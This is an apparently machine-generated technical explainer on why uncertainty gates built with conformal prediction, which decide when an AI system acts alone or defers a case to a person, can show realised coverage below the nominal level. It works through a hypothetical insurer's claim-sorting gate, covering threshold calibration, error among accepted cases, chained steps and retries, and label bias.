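# Diagnosing uncertainty gates whose realised coverage falls short of the nominal level

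## What a 95 percent gate promises

An uncertainty gate is a rule that uses a calibrated uncertainty measure to decide whether an AI system acts alone or passes a case to a person. "Calibrated" means that someone has set the measure against cases with known answers. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) write in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that a system without a gate either acts on every answer, including wrong ones, or leaves every answer to reviewers, whose capacity then limits throughput.

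Many gates come with a number, often 95 percent. In the gates described here, that number is the nominal coverage, which is the share of cases whose right answer should be in the short list of answers the gate keeps. Realised coverage is the share of cases in use whose right answer was in that list, and the coverage gap is nominal coverage minus realised coverage. A gap of a few points can be due to chance in sampling or to a gate that no longer fits the work it does, and the headline figure alone can't distinguish the two.

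### An insurer's gate

A hypothetical insurer uses a language model to sort incoming claims into twelve categories, such as water damage and theft. For each claim, the model assigns a probability to every category. The gate scores each category as one minus its probability, so a higher score means a worse fit with the model's output. The gate keeps every category whose score is at or below a fixed threshold, and these categories form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one category, the system processes the claim under that category with no human involvement. Otherwise, the claim goes to a claims handler.

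Suppose the threshold is 0.88, so that a category needs a probability of at least 0.12 to stay in the set. A claim for a burst pipe gets 0.93 for water damage and no more than 0.04 for anything else, so the system processes it without a handler. A claim filed after a storm gets 0.55 for storm damage and 0.38 for water damage. Both categories stay in the set, and a handler chooses between them. Occasionally, the probability for a garbled claim is spread so thinly that no category reaches 0.12. The set is then empty, and the claim also goes to a handler.

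Researchers have built such gates. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services and HSBC have three language models debate multiple-choice questions, average their stated probabilities, and use one minus the average as the score. If one answer remains in the prediction set, the system acts on it automatically. If several remain, they go to an expert as a shortlist, and if none remain, the case gets a full manual review. The gate in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) accepts a model's label for an image when it is the only one in the set, and otherwise uses the set to choose which expert should see the case.

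The insurer computed its threshold from 500 labelled claims, aiming for 95 percent coverage. With the gate in use, it draws an audit sample of 300 claims from live traffic with known sampling probabilities. Staff label these claims only to measure the gate. The prediction set contains the right category for 274 of them, or 91.3 percent. The other 26 are misses, compared with about 15 expected from a gate exactly on target. The coverage gap is 3.7 percentage points.

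### Setting the threshold

People usually choose a threshold by tuning it on a validation set until the results look right. *ConformalGuard* (2026) warns that such a threshold can overfit the validation data, so that the error rate in deployment differs substantially from the target. Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, replaces the tuning with a counting rule backed by a proof. The version below follows *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022).

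1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute the score of the right answer and ignore the other answers.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.95⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. That score is the threshold.

For the insurer, 501 × 0.95 is 475.95, which rounds up to 476. The 476th smallest score among its 500 claims is 0.88, and 24 claims scored higher.

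With 500 calibration cases, the "+ 1" raises the threshold by only one rank, from 475 to 476. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain it as a safety margin. The miss rate on the calibration set is a noisy estimate of the true rate, so a threshold that just meets the target there does not quite guarantee it on new cases. The margin matters more with small calibration sets. With 40 cases, the uncorrected rank of 38 yields average coverage of 38/41, or 92.7 percent, while the corrected rank of 39 yields 95.1 percent. With fewer than 19 cases, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of cases, so the threshold is infinite and every set includes every answer.

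Step 1 is easy to break without noticing. A model that has trained on the calibration claims will give their correct categories inflated probabilities, making the scores and the threshold too low. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain why a team loses the guarantee even if it only uses the calibration set to pick whichever of two finished models has the lower error.

### Why the right answer lands in the set

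The prediction set contains a new claim's right category exactly when that category's score is at or below the threshold. Nobody knows this score when the claim arrives, but we can imagine adding it to the 500 calibration scores and sorting all 501. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. If nothing sets the new claim apart from the calibration claims, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 places.

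In place 476 or lower, at most 475 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot have passed the 476th, which is the threshold. In place 477 or higher, at least 476 calibration scores lie below it, and the threshold is one of them. The gate therefore keeps the right category in 476 of 501 equally likely outcomes, a probability of 95.01 percent. For a general n and a permitted miss rate α, here 0.05, the same count gives

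P(right answer in the set) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee depends on the phrase "equally likely", which assumes exchangeability: shuffling the calibration cases and the new cases together would not change their joint distribution. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it informally, saying that the new case has no special status among the calibration cases. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it, and so do random draws without replacement from a single finite pile. If the insurer had pooled a year's claims, shuffled them, calibrated on 500 and run the gate on the rest, the assumption would have held by construction. Real gates are calibrated on past cases and run on future ones without such a shuffle, so exchangeability isn't guaranteed.

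The scores must be exchangeable too, and they are if the cases are exchangeable and the same function scores every case, old and new. If an engineer rewords the model's prompt after calibration, the live scores come from a different function, and the argument fails even though the claims themselves have not changed.

The proof does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise would give valid coverage, though the prediction sets would be too large to be useful. Under exchangeability, a weak model produces larger prediction sets and too much work for handlers, but it does not change average coverage. This matters for diagnosis because a weak model is the first thing people suspect.

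*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney-disease models against a 90 percent coverage target. Four met it on the original test data, but a logistic regression reached only 80.3 percent, which the study links to that model's poorly calibrated probabilities. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which holds for any scores. An unlucky draw or an error in the procedure would be a more likely cause.

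The one real exception appears in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026), which builds prediction sets from the answers a language model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. If the model never produces the right answer, the set cannot contain it, and coverage falls short by the share of such questions. The insurer's model scores all twelve categories every time, so this can happen only when a claim belongs to a category not on the list.

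### What the guarantee leaves out

The property just proved is called marginal coverage. It is an average over both new cases and all the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn. The insurer drew only one set, and the true coverage with that set will be somewhat above or below 95 percent by chance.

A gate can meet its target on average and still fail for a particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups of people, one that the prediction sets always cover and one that they never cover. If businesses file 5 percent of the insurer's claims, a gate that covers every household claim and misses every business claim meets its 95 percent target exactly. Milder failures occur in practice. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports classifiers that met the guarantee on test data like their calibration data, but not for individual subsets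 of classes. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) raises the same objection for population subgroups in surveys.

A single week is also a subgroup. Three weeks at 99 percent coverage and one at 83 percent average 95 percent if each has the same number of claims, but the handlers working in the fourth week still get only 83 percent.

The guarantee also does not extend to the cases on which the system acts alone. Wang and colleagues stress that it concerns whether the set contains the right answer, not how often a single-answer set is correct. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows that selecting only the single-answer sets invalidates the usual guarantee for those cases. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, finds that gates with similar coverage can differ materially in how often they act, defer and err. Error among accepted cases, the share of the system's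 unaided decisions that are wrong, therefore needs to be measured separately.

### Coverage once the threshold is fixed

Once calibration is done, the insurer has one threshold, 0.88, rather than an average over possible calibration sets. That threshold's true coverage is the probability that a new claim's right category scores 0.88 or less, which is the distribution function of right-category scores evaluated at 0.88. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this identity to prove how coverage varies between calibration sets, and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies it to a population that has changed since calibration.

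The identity means that coverage at a given threshold depends only on the distribution of right-category scores. Claims may have become harder, or the mix of categories may have changed. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that any such distribution shift (a difference between calibration and use in the cases, or in their relation to the right answers) affects the guarantee through the distribution of scores. If 5 percent of right-category scores used to exceed 0.88 and 8.7 percent do now, true coverage is 91.3 percent, whatever the reason. Coverage can fall much further. When the five models in the kidney-disease study were applied to a cohort from a hospital database, their coverage fell to between 20.6 and 24.7 percent, against the same 90 percent target.

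Coverage can also exceed the target, which is a fault too, because prediction sets are then longer than they need to be and handlers receive claims that the system could have processed. Under exchangeability and without tied scores, average coverage cannot exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1), which for the insurer is 0.2 points. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a lemma that allows for ties by adding to this limit the largest share of cases that have the same score. If 4 percent of the insurer's right-category scores were identical, average coverage could be as high as 99 percent.

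This is a practical concern with language models. When Alves and Vermeersch prompted a model to rate its own answers, its ratings took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers with one prompting method and 13 with another.

The results of Wang and colleagues give an idea of what extra coverage costs. On law questions, 6.2 percent of cases reached a single answer at a 95 percent target, against 20.9 percent at a 90 percent target. (On mathematics the order reversed slightly, 98.2 against 97.8 percent, since at the lower target some questions ended up with no answer in the set.)

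### Four places to look

Write q for the threshold in use. Let C(q) be the share of claims in the calibration population whose right category scores q or less, and U(q) the same share among the claims now arriving. Then the measured gap splits into three differences:

0.95 − measured coverage = [0.95 − C(q)] + [C(q) − U(q)] + [U(q) − measured coverage].

The first bracket is the difference between the target and the coverage the threshold delivers on the population it came from. This difference can arise by chance, through the draw of the 500 calibration claims, or from a badly computed threshold, such as one taken from the wrong rank or from claims the model had trained on. The middle bracket reflects a change in the scores, because either the claims or the system that scores them has changed. The last bracket is the difference between true coverage and the figure on the audit report. It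 can result from wrong labels, a badly drawn sample, or chance, since the audit sample has only 300 claims.

A gap can therefore come from the measurement, from chance, from a badly computed threshold, or from scores that have changed. It makes sense to check them in that order. A team that recomputes its threshold to fix a labelling error will make a correct gate inaccurate, and one that looks for a cause behind ordinary sampling noise will probably settle on a false one. These effects can also cancel out. A threshold set too high may hide a real change in the claims, so measured coverage of exactly 95 percent does not prove that each part is correct.

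## Check which rate the workflow depends on

The measurement check starts with what the dashboard counts, because a gate set to a coverage target can look faulty when the dashboard plots a different rate under the same name. In work on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, "coverage" means the share of cases that the model answers, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) explains in its review of the field. Calibrating a gate to its coverage target does not control this share, which is the acceptance rate.

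### Three rates from 1,000 claims

Suppose the insurer labels 1,000 claims and finds 50 misses. The gate left a single category for 700 of the claims, and 45 of the misses are among those 700.

| | Single category (system acts) | Several or none (handler decides) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right category in the set | 655 | 295 | 950 |
| Miss | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The three rates use different parts of this table:

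- Realised coverage = claims with the right category in the set / all claims = 950/1,000 = 95 percent.
- Acceptance rate = claims with a single category / all claims = 700/1,000 = 70 percent.
- Error among accepted cases = misses with a single category / claims with a single category = 45/700 = 6.4 percent.

When the set holds only one category, a miss is a wrong automatic decision. Coverage is exactly on target here, yet 6.4 percent of the automatic decisions are wrong. The other five misses go to a handler, who may not notice that the right category is missing from the list.

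Dividing by the wrong total can also produce a gap where none exists. Suppose only 520 of the 1,000 claims had a single category, and 45 of those were again misses. The system would then be right in 475 of 520 automatic decisions, or 91.3 percent. A dashboard showing that figure as "coverage" would match the insurer's audit result, although true coverage is still 95 percent.

A fourth rate, easily confused with the third, is the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. For the insurer, it is 45/1,000, or 4.5 percent. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) presents a method that limits this rate. On MASSIVE, a benchmark of requests to virtual assistants, the method accepted 94.0 percent of requests with a limit of 6.3 percent, so the error rate among accepted requests was at most 6.3/94.0, or 6.7 percent. The two limits are close because the method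 accepted nearly all requests. If it had accepted only 20 percent, the same 6.3 percent limit would have allowed almost a third of the accepted requests to be wrong.

### Why coverage leaves the error open

The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the miss rates on the two sides of the gate:

miss rate = acceptance rate × error among accepted cases + (1 − acceptance rate) × miss rate among deferred cases.

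For the insurer, the overall miss rate is 0.70 × 6.4 + 0.30 × 1.7 = 5 percent. Coverage fixes only this total. The error rate among accepted cases can be anything from zero to the overall miss rate divided by the acceptance rate, which is 7.1 percent at 70 percent acceptance and 25 percent at 20 percent acceptance. Wang and colleagues' debate gate accepted 6.2 percent of law questions, and at that rate 95 percent coverage allows up to 81 percent of the accepted answers to be wrong, though nothing suggests that this many were.

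Zwart traces the problem to the proof of coverage, which uses only the rank of the right answer's score. Whether a set has one member also depends on the wrong answers' scores. Suppose the model gives a garbled claim's right category 0.05 and two wrong categories 0.50 and 0.15. The set contains only the two wrong categories, so the claim goes to a handler. If a new prompt lowers the 0.15 to 0.10 without changing the right category's score, the set shrinks to one wrong category and the system acts on it. Coverage is unchanged because the set misses the right category both times, but the number of wrong automatic decisions has gone up.

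Designers can deliberately change the acceptance rate. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets that more often contain a single label while keeping the same coverage guarantee. Whether that helps depends on which cases end up with a single label.

Zwart's results on Tox21, a benchmark for predicting whether molecules are toxic, show that the error rate for one predicted label can be much higher than the overall rate. On one of the benchmark's twelve endpoints, 76.8 percent of held-out molecules had a single-label set and 8.1 percent had a wrong one, so the error rate among accepted cases was 10.5 percent. Toxic molecules were rare, and splitting the published rates by predicted label gives an error rate of about 2 percent when the single label was "non-toxic" and about 40 percent when it was "toxic". A rule that acts on every single-label set accepts both outputs despite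 this difference.

Zwart also shows that acting on a single-answer set can be the wrong choice even when coverage is at the nominal level. The system should act only if its errors are expected to cost less than sending the case to a person. Suppose a wrongly sorted claim costs the insurer €200 to correct, and a handler, who always gets it right, costs €10 per claim. The break-even error rate is 5 percent. At 6.4 percent, automatic processing costs €12.86 per claim in corrections, so the insurer would do better to send all 700 claims to handlers. It would do better still to find the categories where the errors concentrate.

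In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals murky. They note that applied papers sometimes present the average guarantee as a statement about an individual case. When a 95 percent gate returns a set containing a single answer, that doesn't mean the answer has a 95 percent chance of being right.

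The insurer can get the error rate for single-category sets from its existing audit by recording the size of each claim's set. If 210 of the 300 audited claims had a single category, the insurer can tell from coverage alone only that their error rate is between zero and 12.4 percent, because anywhere from none to all of the 26 misses could be among them.

### Certifying the error among accepted cases

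A team whose workflow depends on the error among accepted cases can calibrate for that rate directly, but the counting rule for coverage does not work for it. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that this method certifies an average over all cases, whereas the error among accepted cases is a ratio with a random denominator. The ratio can also rise when the gate becomes stricter. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong and a stricter threshold rejects 20 of the correct ones, the error rises from 5 to 5.6 percent. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) develops a calibration method for rates that behave like this.

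*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives a procedure that works with any uncertainty score. Its threshold determines which cases the system accepts, rather than which answers stay in a set. For example, the insurer could accept a claim when the probability of its most likely category is high enough.

1. Choose the highest tolerable error among accepted cases, say 5 percent, and the permitted chance of a false certificate, say 10 percent.
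2. List a few candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration outcomes.
3. For each candidate, count the calibration claims it accepts and the wrong decisions among them.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which so few wrong decisions, or fewer, would turn up with a probability of only 10 percent.
5. Keep the most permissive candidate whose bound is no higher than 5 percent, after allowing for the number of candidates tried.
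6. If none passes, send every claim to a handler.

With the insurer's 500 calibration claims, the counts might look like this:

| Lowest probability accepted | Claims accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.85 | 330 | 13 | 3.9% | 5.7% |

The last candidate's observed error is below 5 percent, but 330 claims are too few to exclude a true error above it.

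The bound works because every calibration claim is rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. Given how many claims a threshold accepts, the number of those that are wrong follows a binomial distribution. Dong and Shinnou state their result under exchangeability, but this step of the proof needs the stronger assumption of independent draws.

The correction in step 5 is necessary because each bound has its own 10 percent chance of being too low, and a team that tries many candidates will eventually find one that passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides the 10 percent by the number of candidates. With four candidates, each bound must hold with 97.5 percent confidence, and none of the rows above then passes. (The pseudocode in their paper omits the division, so a team should implement the theorem.)

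Fixed-order testing avoids this loss. It is a form of Learn then Test, a framework for certifying a chosen risk at a stated confidence. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) orders the candidates from strict to permissive, tests each at the full 10 percent, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last candidate that passed. The 10 percent does not need to be divided among the candidates, because the procedure can issue a false certificate only if the first candidate whose true error is above the target passes. The chance of this is at most 10 percent. For the insurer, the first three candidates pass and the fourth fails, so the gate accepts claims at 0.90 or above, which is 60 percent of them.

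The data used to certify a threshold must not also be used to produce the candidates. Saeed and colleagues split each calibration set in two, using the first half to fit the uncertainty score and propose thresholds and the second half only to test them. They test the strictest candidate first, but it accepts the fewest cases, so it may fail for lack of data and end the search before candidates with more data are tested. Certifying an error rate of at most 5 percent at 90 percent confidence takes at least 45 accepted cases, even with no wrong decisions.

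Certifying the error does not ensure a useful acceptance rate, since a gate that accepts nothing makes no errors. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* reports that the methods it reviewed maximise or report the acceptance rate but don't guarantee it together with the error. For workflows that also need reliable shortlists, *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to set the size of the prediction sets for those cases.

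### How the rules performed on unfamiliar tasks

Saeed and colleagues compared several such gates in October 2026. They tested three open models, which choose from a numbered list and return a probability for each option. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B three times each, with different random seeds, and tested Phi-4-mini without fine-tuning.

The ten test environments differed from the training tasks. Some had new subject matter, such as bank queries with 77 possible intents. Others had different class frequencies, requests that no listed option covered, or altered option lists. Only a test on the predicted labels reliably detected the changes in class frequencies. In one environment, the researchers removed the right option so that every answer was wrong, and they reported it separately. The other nine environments, with three seeds each, gave 27 tests per model. The target was an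 error rate of at most 10 percent among accepted cases.

| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: tests above 10% | Mean error | Acceptance rate | Qwen3-4B: tests above 10% | Mean error | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets, act on single answers | 14 of 27 | 24.5% | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 12.1% | 73.8% |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 55.5% |
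| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 55.8% |

The learned score is a logistic regression that predicts errors from the spread of the probabilities, the highest probability, its margin over the second highest, and the number of options.

Calibrating for the wrong rate does not fully explain the conformal sets' failures. The test tasks differed from the calibration data, so none of the three rules had a valid guarantee. The first two rows also use the same score. On the smaller model, changing from a coverage target to a certified error target left the number of failures almost the same, though mean error fell by about a third. The large improvement on that model came with the learned score, possibly because, as Saeed and colleagues suggest, one cut-off on the highest probability cannot suit tasks with very different numbers of options. That advantage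 did not carry over to Phi-4-mini, where error exceeded the target in 2 of 9 tests with the learned score and in none with the certified highest-probability rule. The tests share items across seeds, so the counts don't estimate a failure rate beyond these runs.

At a 5 percent error target, certification mostly failed. With thresholds certified only on data like the training tasks, the gate accepted none of the shifted cases on the smaller model and 1.4 percent on the larger. With 60 to 350 accepted calibration cases, the observed error had to be below about 2 to 3 percent for the bound to pass, and few candidate thresholds met that limit. In one run, the search stopped when the strictest candidate failed, although later ones would have passed. A dashboard that shows no breaches of the error target therefore also needs to show the acceptance rate.

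### Chained steps and retries

So far, each case has involved one decision. Suppose the insurer's system sorts a claim, reads the amount, checks the policy, looks for duplicates and approves payment, with 95 percent coverage at every step. If misses are independent, only 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, of claims have no misses, even though every step meets its coverage target. If the system acts alone at every step with the 6.4 percent error rate from the first table, only 72 percent of claims go through without a wrong decision.

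It isn't safe to assume that the steps miss independently. The share of claims with a miss can range from 5 percent, if all five steps miss on the same claims, to 25 percent, if they miss on different ones. Adding the miss rates gives an upper limit that holds however the misses are related. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies this idea, the Bonferroni correction, to pipelines with a fixed number of steps. Five steps at 99 percent coverage guarantee at least 95 percent for the whole claim, provided each step's guarantee holds for the inputs that earlier steps actually produce. The limit is too cautious when misses cluster. Raising coverage to 99 percent would also move the insurer's threshold at each step from the 476th to the 496th of 500 calibration scores, which means longer sets and more work for handlers.

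Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin to show that accurate confidence at each step does not determine the result of the whole run. Suppose two steps both succeed when the same fair coin lands heads. Each has a 50 percent chance, and so does the run. If the second step instead succeeds on tails, each step still has a 50 percent chance, but the run always fails. Multiplying the step probabilities gives 25 percent in both cases. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact figure is

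P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each succeed 95 percent of the time, both succeed in 90.25 percent of runs when their successes are uncorrelated and in 92.6 percent when the correlation is 0.5. With three or more steps, pairwise correlations don't determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. That chance is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, and measuring those chances requires labelled runs of the complete system.

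There is little evidence on the size of this effect. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step if they had succeeded at earlier ones. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated how often runs stayed free of errors. In chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. The 77 percent figure would be too pessimistic for an agent like those in ALFWorld, but another team couldn't use these results to correct its own estimate.

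Retries can also weaken a gate by giving wrong answers more chances to pass. Suppose the model answers a case wrongly every time and the gate passes one wrong answer in ten. If the system makes up to three attempts, stopping when an answer passes, a wrong answer gets through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. If the model returns the same answer with the same score each time, the probability stays at 10 percent.

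Retries also raise the error rate among accepted cases. Suppose a model always gets the same 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the gate passes 80 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. After one try, 10 of 730 accepted answers are wrong, or 1.4 percent. After three independent tries, about 27 of 920 are wrong, or 2.9 percent. The threshold is unchanged, but a calibration based on single tries no longer describes the system. Lin and colleagues leave retrying agents out of their step-by-step results because a failed step no longer decides whether the run fails.

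In principle, calibrating on whole runs, including retries, fixes both problems. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that if the tasks are exchangeable and one fixed procedure turns each task into a run, with fresh randomness every time, then the runs' scores and outcomes are also exchangeable. Later steps can depend on earlier ones in any way, because that dependence stays within a single run. An agent that carries memory from one task to the next would break the proof's assumptions.

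The guarantee then applies to the run's final result, and each labelled run counts as only one calibration case. The guarantee may also come too late to prevent harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically occurred early and its symptoms appeared much later. By then the agent may have acted on outside services, and restoring its own state does not reverse those actions. A payment step therefore needs a check before it sends money, even if the run as a whole has a certified error rate.

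## Check the labels behind the measured rate

The insurer can check coverage only on claims that someone has labelled with a category. Those claims may differ from the rest of the traffic, the newest claims may not be labelled yet, and some labels may be wrong. Any of these problems can produce a measured coverage of 91.3 percent even when the gate's true coverage is at or near the nominal level.

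### Claims that nobody labels

A handler's decision on a claim also serves as its label, but nobody reviews a claim the system processes alone unless the insurer pays for a check. Labels therefore come mostly from the claims that the gate sends to handlers. This problem is usually called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where nobody learns whether a defendant detained before trial would have returned to court.

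Suppose the gate accepts 800 of 1,000 claims and escalates the other 200 to handlers. Coverage is 97 percent among the accepted claims and 85 percent among the escalated ones, which is possible because the guarantee applies only to average coverage. True coverage across all the claims is (776 + 170)/1,000, or 94.6 percent.

Suppose the insurer has labels for all 200 escalated claims and for a random 5 percent of the accepted ones. About 209 of these 240 labelled claims are covered, so the pooled coverage is 87 percent, and a gap of 0.4 points from the nominal level looks like one of 8 points.

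You can test for this by comparing the mix of labelled claims with the mix of traffic. Escalated claims are 20 percent of the traffic here but 83 percent of the labels. A milder skew is enough to explain the insurer's audit. If 142 of the 300 audited claims were escalated, 274 would be covered on average, which is the number in the audit.

The correction is to weight each label by the inverse of its sampling probability. An accepted claim had a 1 in 20 chance of getting a label, so it counts for 20 claims, and an escalated claim counts for itself. With 38.8 covered claims expected among the 40 accepted ones,

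(20 × 38.8 + 1 × 170) / (20 × 40 + 1 × 200) = 946/1,000 = 94.6 percent.

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy because one more miss among the 40 accepted claims moves it by 2 points. The standard error is about 2.1 points, and would have been 1.2 if the insurer had spread the same 240 labels in proportion to traffic. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when larger groups got more.

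The weights also have to be based on the true audit probabilities. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated a system that always learns the outcome of cases it approves but audits only a tenth of those it flags. They estimated recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags. The estimate was 43 points too low on average without weights, and 3 points too low with correct weights. In a variant where the chance of an audit also depended on the true outcome, but the weights reflected only the model's decision, the estimate was 23 points too high.

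An insurer that treats complaints as labels is in the same position, because customers whose claims were wrongly sorted complain more often, by an unknown amount. An insurer whose handlers pull out accepted claims that look odd is also in this position. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this second situation, in which the person selecting cases has information that the records lack. In general, the data can then only narrow the answer to a range.

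Weighting cannot help if accepted claims never get a label, because a sampling probability of zero has no inverse. The insurer would know that 170 of the 1,000 claims are covered and 30 are not. The other 800 could all be covered or all be misses, so coverage could be anything from 17 to 97 percent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections assume every case has some chance of a label, and that human decisions often break this assumption. A team can fill in the missing labels with the model's calibrated probabilities, which worked well in some of Prati and de Faria's tests, but it cannot check the result in the unlabelled region without auditing some cases there. The insurer therefore needs to label at least a small random sample of accepted claims.

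### Labels that arrive late

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims. If the delay is unrelated to whether the gate was right, the measured rate is only out of date. It becomes biased when labels for misses and covered cases take different lengths of time to arrive.

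Suppose 1,000 claims come in during one week, and 950 of them are covered. Customers object quickly when the insurer puts a claim in the wrong category, but a correct category is confirmed only when the claim closes. After two weeks, the insurer has labels for 40 of the 50 misses but only 420 of the 950 covered claims, so measured coverage is 420/460, or 91.3 percent. Ten weeks later, all the labels are in, and measured coverage for the same claims is 95 percent. The bias can also go the other way. If the insurer finds misses only in a year-end review, measured coverage for the newest weeks is too high.

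A chart that shows the latest figure for every week will then slope downwards even if nothing has changed. The remedy is to compare weeks at equal age. In week 13, the insurer's records might look like this:

| Claims filed in | Coverage read after 2 weeks | After 6 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 91.2% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Week 7 | 91.5% | 93.9% | not yet known |
| Week 11 | 91.3% | not yet known | not yet known |

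Each column is flat, so there is no sign of a real decline, although the latest figures (95.1, 93.9 and 91.3 percent) appear to fall by almost 4 points. If week 11 had been at 88 percent after two weeks, it would deserve a closer look.

This comparison assumes that the delays are stable. A new complaints page could reveal misses sooner and lower the two-week figure with no change in the gate. The insurer should therefore also compare the share of claims with a label at each age, which is 46 percent after two weeks in the example. Equal-age figures can reveal a change in coverage but not its level. To measure the level, the insurer has to wait for the remaining labels from older weeks or have staff label a random sample without waiting for outcomes. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

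Late labels distort some measures more than others. Recall counts only positive cases, so late labels cause little bias on average if those cases all wait about equally long. In 200 simulated runs with this kind of delay, the average bias in recall was close to zero. A single run of a similar set-up by Prati and de Faria, in which labels took 60 steps to arrive for positive cases and 5 for negative ones, gave a recall of 0.859 among the labelled cases against a true value of 0.711, but that run was probably unrepresentative. Coverage counts both covered claims and misses, so it can be biased if one group waits longer for labels than the other. Filling in the pending labels from the model's probabilities made the average recall bias in the 200 runs worse by 5.5 points, because the calibration was fitted to an unrepresentative set of early labels.

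An audit sample can have the same fault if staff leave the difficult claims until last. If the insurer had drawn 330 claims and reported when 300 were finished, coverage in the full sample could have been anywhere from 83.0 percent (274/330) to 92.1 percent (304/330). A report should therefore include the number of claims still pending. Besides making a chart misleading, late labels can leave a threshold out of date when a team recomputes it from recent cases.

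### Labels that are wrong

Most audited claims are covered, so even a low rate of labelling errors among them creates many false misses. Suppose true coverage in an audit sample of 300 claims is 95 percent, with 285 covered claims and 15 misses. The staff wrongly record 5 percent of the covered claims as misses, about 14 claims, and overlook 3 of the 15 real misses. They therefore report 26 misses and 91.3 percent coverage, even though the gate has no fault.

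To test this, a second person should relabel the 26 recorded misses without seeing the first label. In this example, about half would turn out to be covered, leaving 12 misses and a measured coverage of 96 percent. That is too high, because 3 real misses are still among the 274 claims recorded as covered. Rechecking only the misses can only raise measured coverage, so the second person should also relabel a random sample of those 274, and the insurer should weight the results as before.

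Many teams now use another language model, called a judge, to label answers as right or wrong. Suppose the insurer's judge rejects 4 percent of covered claims and passes 20 percent of misses. If true coverage is 95 percent, the judge marks 92.2 percent of claims as covered (0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.922).

In general, let c be true coverage, s the share of covered claims that the judge marks as covered, and f the share of misses that it marks as covered. The judge's figure m is then

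m = c × s + (1 − c) × f,

and solving for c gives

c = (m − f) / (s − f).

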